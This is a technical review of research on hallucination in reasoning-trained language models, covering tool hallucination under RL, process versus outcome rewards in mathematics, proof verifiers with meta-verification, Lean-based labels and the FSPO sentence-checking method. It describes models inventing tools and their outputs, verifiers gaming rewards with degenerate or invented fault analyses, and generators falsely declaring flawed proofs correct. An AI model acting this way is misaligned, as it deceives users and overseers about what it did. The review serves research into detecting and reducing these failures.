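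The most informative experiment compares two versions of the SynTool training with the same data, reward, optimizer and other settings. The model had to write a reasoning chain before each tool call in one version and called tools directly in the other.

| Model | No-tool test | Distractor test | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
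| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because the version that reasoned lost only 2.6 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and gained 9.9 points on a separate test of tool use.

From this, Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning itself, rather than RL in general, is "most closely associated" with the increase. Elsewhere they write, more strongly, that reasoning-focused RL "inherently amplifies" tool hallucination. The more cautious wording is better, because the model trained with reasoning also learned more. Its reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the model trained without reasoning. For each 0.01 of reward gained, the no-tool rate rose by 2.4 points with reasoning and 1.1 without. On the distractor test the figures are 2.0 and 1.5, although a ceiling of 100% limits the first. Some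 of the gap may therefore come from learning tool use more thoroughly, whether or not the model reasons. Yin and colleagues saved the model at regular intervals during their original run, so they could check this by testing an early version whose reward was also about 0.28.

They also compared eight pairs of released models or modes, and the reasoning version had the higher rate in all sixteen comparisons. The gap varied widely and was largest in small models. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had a no-tool rate of 74.3%, against 34.8% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. For Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, the rates were 4.4% with reasoning and 1.0% without, or about 13 responses against 3.

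Yin and colleagues' explanation for the rise in tool hallucination is weaker than their behavioral evidence for it. After the mathematics training, the model's internal activations had changed much more on tool requests than on mathematics problems, which they interpret as unintended damage to tool-related processing. But after the SynTool training, the activations had changed by similar amounts on both. Tool hallucination rose in both runs, so disproportionate damage to tool-related processing can't be the general explanation.

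Yin and colleagues tried two ways to undo the effect. An explicit instruction not to use unlisted tools lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses lowered it to 55.8%, but also lowered the SynTool reward from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but testing two remedies isn't enough to show that. They list feedback on intermediate steps among the methods they didn't try.

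### When reasoning reduces hallucination

Research on medical questions suggests the opposite. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested 11 models on seven tasks and found that explicit reasoning reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons, though that figure doesn't measure the size of the reductions. Recent models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated less to begin with, and reasoning gave them moderate but consistent gains.

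Kim and colleagues added the reasoning through the prompt, without changing the models' parameters. Their result is about whether a given model should reason before it answers a medical question. It doesn't contradict a claim about what training does, because RL could make a model less reliable overall even if that model still did better with reasoning than without it.

The kind of test also matters, as results for Qwen3-32B show. Yao and colleagues found that switching on its thinking mode raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 61.1% to 65.1%. When Yin and colleagues switched on thinking in a model of the same name, its no-tool hallucination rate rose from 5.1% to 8.8%. The best response to a trivia question is usually an answer, which additional reasoning can help the model recall, whereas the best response on the tool tests is always to decline. A change that made the model more likely to answer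 would therefore look like an improvement on trivia and a decline on the tool tests. Similarly, o3 looks good or bad depending on which column of the PersonQA results one reads.

Outcome rewards encourage a model to guess rather than say "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" has an expected reward of 0, so training will favor the guess. Yu and colleagues include this among five possible mechanisms for hallucination in reasoning models and consider it fairly well supported, but they say the decisive experiment has not yet been done.

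### A matched comparison

Yu and colleagues also propose a criterion for when a study would show that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual reliability. One specified intervention must raise reasoning ability and lower factual reliability under matched conditions. Let $\Delta R$ be the change in reasoning ability and $\Delta F$ the change in factual reliability, relative to a control. The adverse effect is present if

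$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

where $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$ are the smallest changes that would matter, which the researchers must choose before the evaluation. The statistical uncertainty must also be small enough to exclude values on the wrong side of either margin. Suppose both margins are 2 points, and a training method raises mathematics accuracy by 6 points, with a plausible range of 4 to 8. If it lowers factual accuracy by 4 points, with a plausible range of 1 to 7, the estimates satisfy the formula but don't establish the effect, because the true loss might be only 1 point.

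A matched experiment on training starts every version from the same model and varies only the feature being tested. One on prompting or thinking modes keeps the model and all other settings fixed. Both kinds must use the same test questions and graders throughout. Researchers must also measure reasoning ability directly and not infer it from a long chain of thought or the label "reasoning model".

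None of the 58 sources in Yu and colleagues' audit met the criterion. Dropping the requirements for margins and statistical uncertainty didn't change the result.

The comparison of twelve pairs fails, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't fix it, because developers who use both SFT and RL also tend to use different data, rewards and amounts of training. According to Yao and colleagues, the two-stage recipe is standard for companies' flagship models, while models with RL alone often serve as an intermediate step that generates training data. A company has good reasons to make its flagship factually reliable. If it included factual questions or examples of admitting ignorance in the training data, those could produce the whole advantage that seems, from the table, to come from the second stage. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would control the data, the number of updates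 and the other settings, but say this would take an extremely large amount of computing power.

None of this shows that reasoning training is harmless. Most studies in the audit were not designed to pass this test, and a study that changes two things at once will fail it whether or not the training does harm. Yu and colleagues say that a failure leaves the question open. The criterion is also narrow because it requires a gain in reasoning. Training that made a model less factual without improving its reasoning would be harmful but would not count.

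### How close the tool experiments come

*The Reasoning Trap* meets more of these conditions than the comparison of released models. Its two SynTool versions started from the same model and shared their data, reward and optimizer, and the same judge graded both on the same requests. The 48.8-point gap on the no-tool test is far too large to be explained by the choice of 296 requests in the benchmark. But a second training run might give a different result, and Yin and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins chosen in advance.

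The measurements of both tool-use skill and hallucination are a harder problem. The SynTool reward measures success at the task the model was trained on, so it isn't an independent test of reasoning. The separate tool-use test compares the reasoning version only with the untrained model, so it can't show that reasoning improved the skill more than direct training did. Inventing a tool and its output is plainly a false claim, but the judge's instructions also count a direct answer to the request as a hallucination, even if the model never mentions a tool. Yu and colleagues accordingly cite the paper as evidence about failures of action. In the distractor test, the system prompt also tells models to call functions as needed, without mentioning that none might fit.

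The GSM8K run comes closer in one respect, because it measures reasoning by accuracy on math problems the model did not train on. It compares the trained model with the model before training, so it can show the effect of the whole training run but not which part caused it.

Even a perfect version of either experiment wouldn't show that rewarding only right answers caused the decline. Both SynTool versions had the same outcome-based reward, and the one without a reasoning chain got only slightly worse. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same data with different rewards, repeat the training several times for each reward, and compare both false answers and unnecessary refusals. Yu and colleagues call for this missing experiment.

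A test of this question would also have to examine the chains. OpenAI, Kim and colleagues, and Yin and colleagues all measured only responses. Yao and colleagues did examine chains, but only those behind wrong answers and only for loops and mismatches, so they would have missed the chain that wrongly gives Mary Shelley's birth year as 1792 and correctly answers yes. Their own example of a mismatch shows how little an answer can reveal about a chain. A model concluded in its chain that the jazz musician Freddie Keppard had founded the Red Hot Peppers, then answered "Fred Hager". The paper lists Keppard as the correct answer, although the band was Jelly Roll Morton's. A response-level score would record only the wrong answer and miss the separate false claim in the chain. The FaithRL experiments did count unsupported claims in chains, and under ordinary GRPO the chains got worse while the answers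 improved.

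## Feedback on each step in mathematics, from word problems to proofs

No experiment on hallucination has yet varied only what training rewards, but research on mathematics has come close. A person can check a line of arithmetic without looking anything up, so researchers were able to compare feedback on answers with feedback on steps years before today's reasoning models existed.

### Word problems

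*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compares outcome-based and process-based training of a 70-billion-parameter language model on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. In the outcome-based version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and then learned to imitate the ones with the right final answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Annotators then read 200 solutions with the right final answer from each model and marked the first major mistake, if any.

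| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating its own right-answer solutions | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then a reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human solutions, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison. The two kinds of feedback led to nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the outcome-based model made more mistakes in the reasoning behind its right answers. The size of the difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both annotators saw it, the rates are 7.9% for the outcome-based model and 4.8% for the other. If one annotator is enough, they are 31.7% and 18.0%.

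One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-based model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2 to get 12, but between the two steps it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

The paper's abstract reports a fall in reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4%, but this difference does not measure the benefit of step-level feedback. The 14.0% is for PaLM, a larger model from earlier work prompted with only a few examples, and the 3.4% is for the system in the last row of the table, whose reward model was trained on final answers alone.

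That reward model estimated, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its estimates agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn against generalizing from this result, since a wrong step in mathematics rarely leads to a right answer. In the question about Mary Shelley's birth, a wrong step can easily lead to the right answer, so a reward model trained on answers would be unlikely to mark 1792 down.

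In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected human feedback on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels for steps in solutions to MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They trained a step verifier on these labels and used it to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. The chosen solutions were right on 78% of a representative sample of the test problems, significantly more than with a verifier trained on outcomes. Unlike in DeepMind's study, step labels clearly improved the answers too.

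Using a verifier to choose among finished solutions is fairly safe, because the model that writes the solutions doesn't adapt to the verifier's mistakes. Training the model directly on the verifier's scores is riskier because it can lead to reward hacking, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns.

### Rewarding steps in a small model

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compares outcome and process rewards without using a learned verifier. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and changed only the reward. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculation matched one in the reference solution, with a penalty for chains more than 1.5 times the reference length. Other versions mixed the two rewards.

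| Reward | Right answers | Valid chains | Steps that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

Rewarding steps raised accuracy by ten points more than rewarding answers did. One likely reason is that partial credit gives a weak model something to learn from. Each question had five rollouts. If each rollout has a 10% chance of success, all five fail 59% of the time, and an outcome reward then provides no signal. The process reward also depends partly on the answer, because the last calculation in a reference solution usually produces it.

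Training on steps alone produced a higher share of right answers but worse reasoning, even though the reward was for the reasoning. In the paper's detailed results, 10 of 45 chains were valid, compared with 18 for the answer-only model and 25 before training, and chain lengths were further from the reference. Some chains repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation. These results contradict the abstract, according to which training on steps alone produced more valid reasoning and chain lengths closer to the reference.

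These figures are shaky because a third of the 45 questions needed six or more steps, compared with 11% of the full test set, and Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once. The model trained with a reward based 10% on steps and 90% on the answer got 49.3% right, worse than with the answer-only reward, which may mean that single runs vary by several points. The reward based 90% on steps and 10% on the answer did well on every measure, but that result needs repeating on a larger model before anyone relies on it.

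### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier for whole proofs

Matching against a reference works poorly for proofs because they can take many valid routes and often have no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to grade proofs without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to grade a sample of the proofs. A proof gets 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

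The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any faults and then gives its own grade. If the expert's grade is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier initially earned

$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This is an outcome reward. It treats the grade as the verifier's answer and doesn't depend on whether the analysis is true. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the expert grades the proof 0. A verifier that overlooks the division, invents a mistake in a different line and also gives 0 gets the full reward. Like the Shelley chain, it reached the right answer through a false claim.

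Shao and colleagues address this with a second check that they call meta-verification. Experts graded the verifier's analyses, and a meta-verifier learned from those grades to judge whether the faults in an analysis exist and justify the grade. The verifier's reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis, again 0, 0.5 or 1. For the proof with the faulty division, the rewards would be as follows.

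| Verifier's analysis | Its grade for the proof | Reward without the second check | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the division | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the division and an imaginary fault | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Names only an imaginary fault | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds no fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second check is easier than the verifier's job because it only has to examine a specific reported fault. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors, so only the expert's grade penalizes a missed fault, as in the last row.

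The analyses' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this score, which raises the same doubt about reward hacking as in Jiao and colleagues' experiment.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence, based on 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics that experts annotated. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but adequately explained what was wrong in only 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a real error.

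Kong and colleagues also trained two verifiers from the same model. One was rewarded only for its verdict, and the other was also rewarded for the quality of its reasons. The verdict-only verifier rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, while the other rejected 72.1% and was slightly better at accepting valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gap in rejection rates amounts to a few proofs. Their second check was also stronger than DeepSeek's, because it compared each analysis with an expert's annotation.

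A different remedy is to screen out bad analyses without checking their mathematics. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) at first rewarded only the verdict, which a random guess gets right half the time. The verifiers began to write loops, repeated phrases and abrupt conclusions, and training reinforced these defects because some of the responses containing them ended in the right verdict. The verifiers often degraded severely within 5 to 10 training steps. *ProofVerifier* then added a language model that denies the reward to any response with such defects. This filter helped keep training stable, and the largest verifier's accuracy rose from 72.5% before training to 82.4%. But the filter doesn't check whether a reported fault exists, so a fluent analysis of an imaginary mistake can still earn the full reward if its verdict is right.

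### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

With a verifier in place, DeepSeek trained a generator to write proofs. A model asked to prove something and assess its own work in one response tended to declare the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. The generator therefore had to write a proof $Y$ followed by a self-assessment $Z$ with a grade $s'$, and the reward covered both:

$$R = R_{\text{format}}(Y,Z) \cdot \big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\big), \qquad R_Z = \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

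Here $R_Y = s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, and $R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$ is the grade for the faults that the generator admits. The possible rewards include these:

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims it is correct | 1.00 |
| 1 | Claims a fatal flaw | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Names the minor errors and gives 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Claims it is correct | 0.50 |
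| 0 | Names the fatal flaw and gives 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Claims it is correct | 0 |

A correct proof is always worth more than an honest failure, which is worth more than a false claim of success. The best strategy is to find and fix faults before submitting, as DeepSeek intended.

The incentive is weaker when a proof seems flawed but the generator can't find the flaw. Suppose a proof has a 40% chance of getting 1 and a 60% chance of getting 0. Claiming that it is correct adds an expected $0.24 \times 0.4 = 0.096$ to the reward. Admitting a flaw adds to the reward only if the named flaw is real. If the generator would name a real one half the time, the admission adds an expected $0.24 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.072$. Claiming that the proof is correct therefore has the higher expected reward, although the proof is probably wrong. The formula has no separate reward for saying "I doubt this, but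 I can't say why".

The reward also treats the verifier's grade as correct, so a generator that makes a mistake the verifier always misses gets full marks for both the proof and the claim that it is correct. The reward applies to the proof and self-assessment in the final response, not to the thinking that precedes them. The generator can therefore try out bad ideas and drop them, which fits the view of a chain of thought as a workspace, but the method doesn't directly train the chain to be truthful.

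As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. DeepSeek ran many verifier analyses on each new proof, which made it more likely that one would catch a subtle fault. It then used meta-verifier votes to check any faults the analyses reported. A proof got the lowest grade that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

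### Contest results and a successor

DeepSeek tested the final model with a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 analyses, for at most 16 rounds. Experts graded the results.

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, gold-medal level |
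| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved and partial credit on another, gold-medal level |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

The generator usually identified real faults in its own proofs when it didn't fully solve a problem. This is better evidence of honest self-assessment than the medals, since a model could win medals while misjudging its failures.

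Results of this kind may not require the reward for self-assessment. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's entry to the 2026 IMO, which largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but set the weight on the proof to 1 and the weight on self-assessment to 0. The entry scored 30 of 42 points, one above the cutoff for gold. But the system had other ways to learn to criticize proofs. One of its three models had trained on over 236,000 examples of proof verification, and separate passes judged every proof.

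Moshkov and colleagues also measured how reliable such judgments are. Their system accepted a proof during the search only if two models, judging it eight times each, gave it full marks all 16 times. On a set of 300 difficult proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect ones and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring full marks in only 14 of the 16 judgments would have rejected fewer correct proofs (59.4%) but accepted more incorrect ones (17.0%). The strict rule suits a search because a rejected proof can stay in the pool for revision, but as a training reward it would give zero to about four in five of the correct proofs in that set.

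Unanimity didn't remove every error. One accepted proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Three Nvidia models gave it full marks in all 24 judgments, while a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave it 0. At the IMO itself, a similar jury and Nvidia's own verifier both estimated about 32 points, two more than the official graders awarded. The excess came entirely from two problems that both graded too generously, so even verifiers from different companies can make the same mistakes.

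### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean removes the need to trust a verifier's judgment of each step. It is a program that tests whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the assumptions, definitions and earlier results. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts this kind of check with a learned step verifier, which predicts whether a step is right and can be gamed. A formal proof that passes has a clean-chain rate of 100% for its logic, however many steps it has.

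Translating an ordinary proof into Lean takes expert effort, and Lean can reject a sound step because the author applied a rewriting rule in the wrong direction or used an automatic tool that couldn't fill a gap. A formal proof can also differ from the prose beside it, in which case passing the check doesn't show that the prose is true.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to train a verifier for ordinary mathematical prose. A language model wrote each proof as pairs of steps, one in English and one in Lean, without seeing Lean's output. If a Lean step failed, a second model judged whether the mathematics was wrong or only the Lean code. *LeanPRM* labeled the English steps before the first mathematical error "correct", and the step with the error and all later steps "incorrect". This produced 152,005 step labels without human annotators.

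The labels are less exact than Lean itself. An audit by another language model found that 13 of 30 steps labeled as unjustified assumptions were sound, as were 13 of 30 labeled as invalid inequalities. Most of these steps were mislabeled because their Lean version had failed for formal reasons. Training on the labels still helped a 4-billion-parameter verifier, which then labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, compared with 60.3% after the same amount of training on PRM800K's human labels and 48.2% before training. The test proofs were labeled by the same procedure, which favors the Lean-trained verifier, but it also scored higher than the PRM800K-trained one on three of four outside benchmarks. The exception was ProcessBench, where the PRM800K-trained verifier scored 83.0 and the Lean-trained one 74.9.

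Most factual claims can't be checked this way. Lean can check the arithmetic that leads from Shelley's birth year to her age, but the year has to enter the proof as an assumption because no set of axioms implies it. Lean would accept a valid derivation from 1792 as readily as one from 1797. To verify the year, someone has to consult a record, decide whether it is reliable and check that it concerns the right person. Different claims also need different kinds of evidence, among which Yu and colleagues list sources, regions of an image, formal constraints and executable tests. Some claims, such as who holds an office, stop being true after a while. A training method for factual text, such as Li and Ng's sentence-by-sentence checking, therefore needs a way to choose evidence and has to rely on a fallible verifier to compare each claim with it.

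## FSPO: checking each sentence against evidence

Li and Ng train on questions that already come with evidence, so they don't have to find it. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), compares each sentence of a reasoning chain with passages from Wikipedia and adjusts how strongly GRPO reinforces that sentence. They presented it at NeurIPS 2025 under the new title *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*.

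### Twelve models and 200 errors

The new title refers to a comparison of six reasoning models with six non-reasoning counterparts on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA has 817 questions and HalluQA has 450 in Chinese, and a judge model decides whether each answer is truthful. HaluEval-QA has 10,000 questions with two candidate answers each, and the tested model must pick the correct one. Li and Ng found that the reasoning models hallucinated much more on all three.

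Their main results table gives scores, where higher is better, for both members of three of these pairs. It also gives scores for two OpenAI models outside the comparison, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

| Counterpart → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
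| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

This is weak evidence against RL. Only two of the six reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, were trained with large-scale RL. The other four learned by imitating reasoning chains written by R1, and the two of them that appear in the table have by far the lowest scores. OpenAI's o1 was also trained with RL, and it beat GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

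R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6% on HaluEval, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. To choose the false answer that consistently, a model would have to distinguish it from the true one. It seems more likely that many responses contained no usable choice, perhaps because they broke off early or ignored the required format. If so, the benchmark counted some unusable responses as hallucinations.

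Li and Ng also manually checked why R1 gave wrong answers to 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly. The most common cause was a mistake in the reasoning. The second most common was a correct chain followed by a wrong answer. In other cases, which they call "overthinking", the chain contained reasoning that could have led to the right answer, but R1 continued until it reached a wrong one. The remaining cases included incomplete responses.

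They suggest that outcome rewards may be the cause, because they ignore the intermediate steps. The 200 cases are a poor test of that idea. All of them have wrong answers, so none can be like the Shelley chain, which contains a false date but reaches the right answer. There is also no matching study of V3's errors, and most wrong answers from any model that reasons first will probably involve a mistake in the reasoning.

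### Three theorems about outcome rewards

Li and Ng offer three theorems to explain why rewarding only right answers would cause hallucination. The first is about the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters. Training estimates it from sampled rollouts, so the estimate varies from sample to sample. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. In the simplified setup of the proof, a rollout contributes a fixed vector $v$ if its answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. The average contribution is $pv$, and the variance is

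$$p(1-p)\,\|v\|^2$$

This variance depends on $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks toward zero as right answers become rarer, although the theorem states that the variance is "extremely high" when $p$ is small. The variance divided by the squared length of the average is $(1-p)/p$, which does grow as $p$ shrinks.

| Chance of a right answer | Variance, with $v$ of length 1 | Variance relative to squared mean |
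|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 99 |

The relative version does appear in the proof, and the proof's practical point still holds. When right answers are rare, most groups of rollouts provide no signal. If only one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65, compared with −0.38 for each of the others. Learning from rare, large updates is slow and erratic. However, the theorem does not imply that the noise favors false sentences over true ones.

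The second theorem is about entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. According to the theorem, maximizing an outcome reward forces entropy to stay above some minimum, which raises the risk of hallucination. The proof largely assumes this minimum by requiring the model to keep at least a small probability on every output in some unexplored set. An outcome reward doesn't impose that requirement, though it may be sensible for exploration. A model that gives one correct response with certainty has zero entropy and the highest possible reward. Even when entropy is high, a model can vary its wording or the order of its steps without varying its facts.

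The third theorem is that training can get stuck. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, every reward is zero, so the estimated gradient is also zero and the model doesn't improve. This is correct, although "spurious local optima" is an odd name for it, since zero is the lowest reward available. The theorem explains how a model can remain confidently wrong, but not why there are false claims in reasoning chains that end in right answers.

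The Shelley chain is one such case, because an outcome reward gives no signal about the date when every rollout answers yes. None of the three theorems covers this case, though checking individual sentences seems most useful there.

### Scoring sentences and combining the rewards

FSPO splits the chain into sentences $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and gives each one a score based on the evidence:

$$R_{\text{fact}}(z_j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the evidence entails the sentence} \\ 0 & \text{if the sentence is neutral} \\ -1 & \text{if the evidence contradicts it} \end{cases}$$

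To entail a sentence means to fully support it. Neutral sentences include remarks such as "Wait", so a chain is neither rewarded nor penalized for them directly. The total reward for a rollout $y$ is

$$R(y) = R_{\text{answer}}(y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{fact}}(z_j)$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The total can range from −1 to 2.

This sum alone would change how training treats the four rollouts about Shelley's birth from the start of the report. If the evidence gives her dates correctly and each chain counts as one sentence, the totals are 2, 0, 1 and −1, and the advantages are about 1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and −1.34. The rollout with the false 1792 and a right answer now gets a negative advantage, while the one with the true 1797 and a wrong answer gets a positive one.

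A drawback is that the advantage also applies to the answer, so the second rollout's correct "yes" gets −0.45 while the third rollout's incorrect "no" gets +0.45. If the two parts of the reward have equal weights, a wrong answer with a fully supported chain gets a higher reward than a right answer with a fully contradicted chain.

### The sign flip

A chain usually mixes true and false sentences, and the total reward can't tell them apart. FSPO therefore changes the advantage sentence by sentence. If rollout $i$ has a positive advantage $A_i$, its contradicted sentences get $-A_i$. If $A_i$ is negative, its supported sentences get $-A_i$, which is positive. All other sentences keep $A_i$. The same rule can be written more compactly:

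$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \begin{cases} |A_i| & \text{if token } t \text{ is in a supported sentence} \\ -|A_i| & \text{if it is in a contradicted sentence} \\ A_i & \text{if it is in a neutral sentence} \end{cases}$$

If four rollouts have total rewards of 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.72.

| Answer | Supported, neutral and contradicted sentences | Total reward | Advantage if supported | If neutral | If contradicted |
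|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3, 0, 1 | 1.5 | +1.31 | +1.31 | −1.31 |
| Right | 1, 2, 2 | 0.8 | +0.35 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Wrong | 3, 1, 1 | 0.4 | +0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Wrong | 1, 0, 3 | −0.5 | +1.45 | −1.45 | −1.45 |

The contradicted sentence in the best rollout gets −1.31 instead of the +1.31 that ordinary GRPO would have given it, a correction that an outcome reward can't make.

The sizes are harder to justify. The one supported sentence in the worst rollout gets +1.45, more than any supported sentence in the best rollout. The same true birth date would get +1.45 in one rollout and +0.21 in another, because the verdict determines only the direction of the push, while its strength depends on how far the whole rollout was from average. The most strongly encouraged sentence in a group can therefore come from the worst rollout, and it may have contributed nothing to answering the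 question.

The flip also removes a useful property of GRPO. If all four rollouts contain the same sentence, its ordinary advantages average to zero, so training does not reinforce it on net. Under FSPO, a supported sentence that appears in all four gets an average advantage of +0.83. Training can therefore keep reinforcing a sentence that restates an obvious fact from the evidence, even if the sentence never helps.

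Li and Ng argue that the flip lets training escape the trap in their third theorem because a supported or contradicted sentence always produces a nonzero gradient, but their formula doesn't guarantee that. If the model writes the same chain and the same wrong answer every time, all the total rewards are equal and every $A_i$ is zero, so flipping its sign has no effect. FSPO can help only if the rollouts get different total rewards. In practice they often will, which is an advantage over an outcome reward, which gives zero to every wrong answer.

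### What the verifier can and can't distinguish

Li and Ng trained on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require combining facts from several passages. Each question came with its answer and the relevant Wikipedia text. They also included about 8,000 mathematics problems. For these they used ordinary GRPO with an outcome reward, so the sentence check applied to only about a fifth of the training questions.

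The verifier was HHEM-2.1, a hallucination detector from the company Vectara. According to Vectara, the open version scores text from 0, if the source doesn't support it at all, to 1, if the source fully supports it. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists 0.5 as the recommended cutoff.

FSPO needs three verdicts, and the paper doesn't explain how Li and Ng got them from one score. A low score can mean either that the evidence contradicts a statement or that it just doesn't support it. Suppose the evidence gives only Mary Shelley's dates, and a reasoning chain includes the true statement that her husband was a poet. The evidence neither supports nor contradicts that statement. If the conversion rule treats low scores as contradictions, FSPO will penalize the model for a true statement, which would partly train it to say only what the passages contain.

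Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), who developed FaithRL, also used HHEM-2.1 as their verifier. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, they checked it against human labels for 200 responses to HotpotQA questions and reported a recall of 83.25% and a precision of 86.14%. If those figures refer to unfaithful sentences, the verifier missed about one in six of them, and about one in seven of its flags was a false alarm. A false alarm matters under FSPO because a true sentence in the best rollout above would get −1.31 instead of +1.31.

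### Results on answers

Li and Ng trained three models for one pass through the data, with eight rollouts per question. The scores before and after training were as follows.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 38.2 → 58.4 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 26.4 → 41.1 |
| HaluEval-QA | 48.0 → 83.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 36.7 → 67.1 |
| HalluQA | 39.5 → 52.0 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 12.2 → 42.0 |
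| GSM8K | 65.2 → 89.5 | 73.2 → 89.4 | 77.5 → 86.2 |
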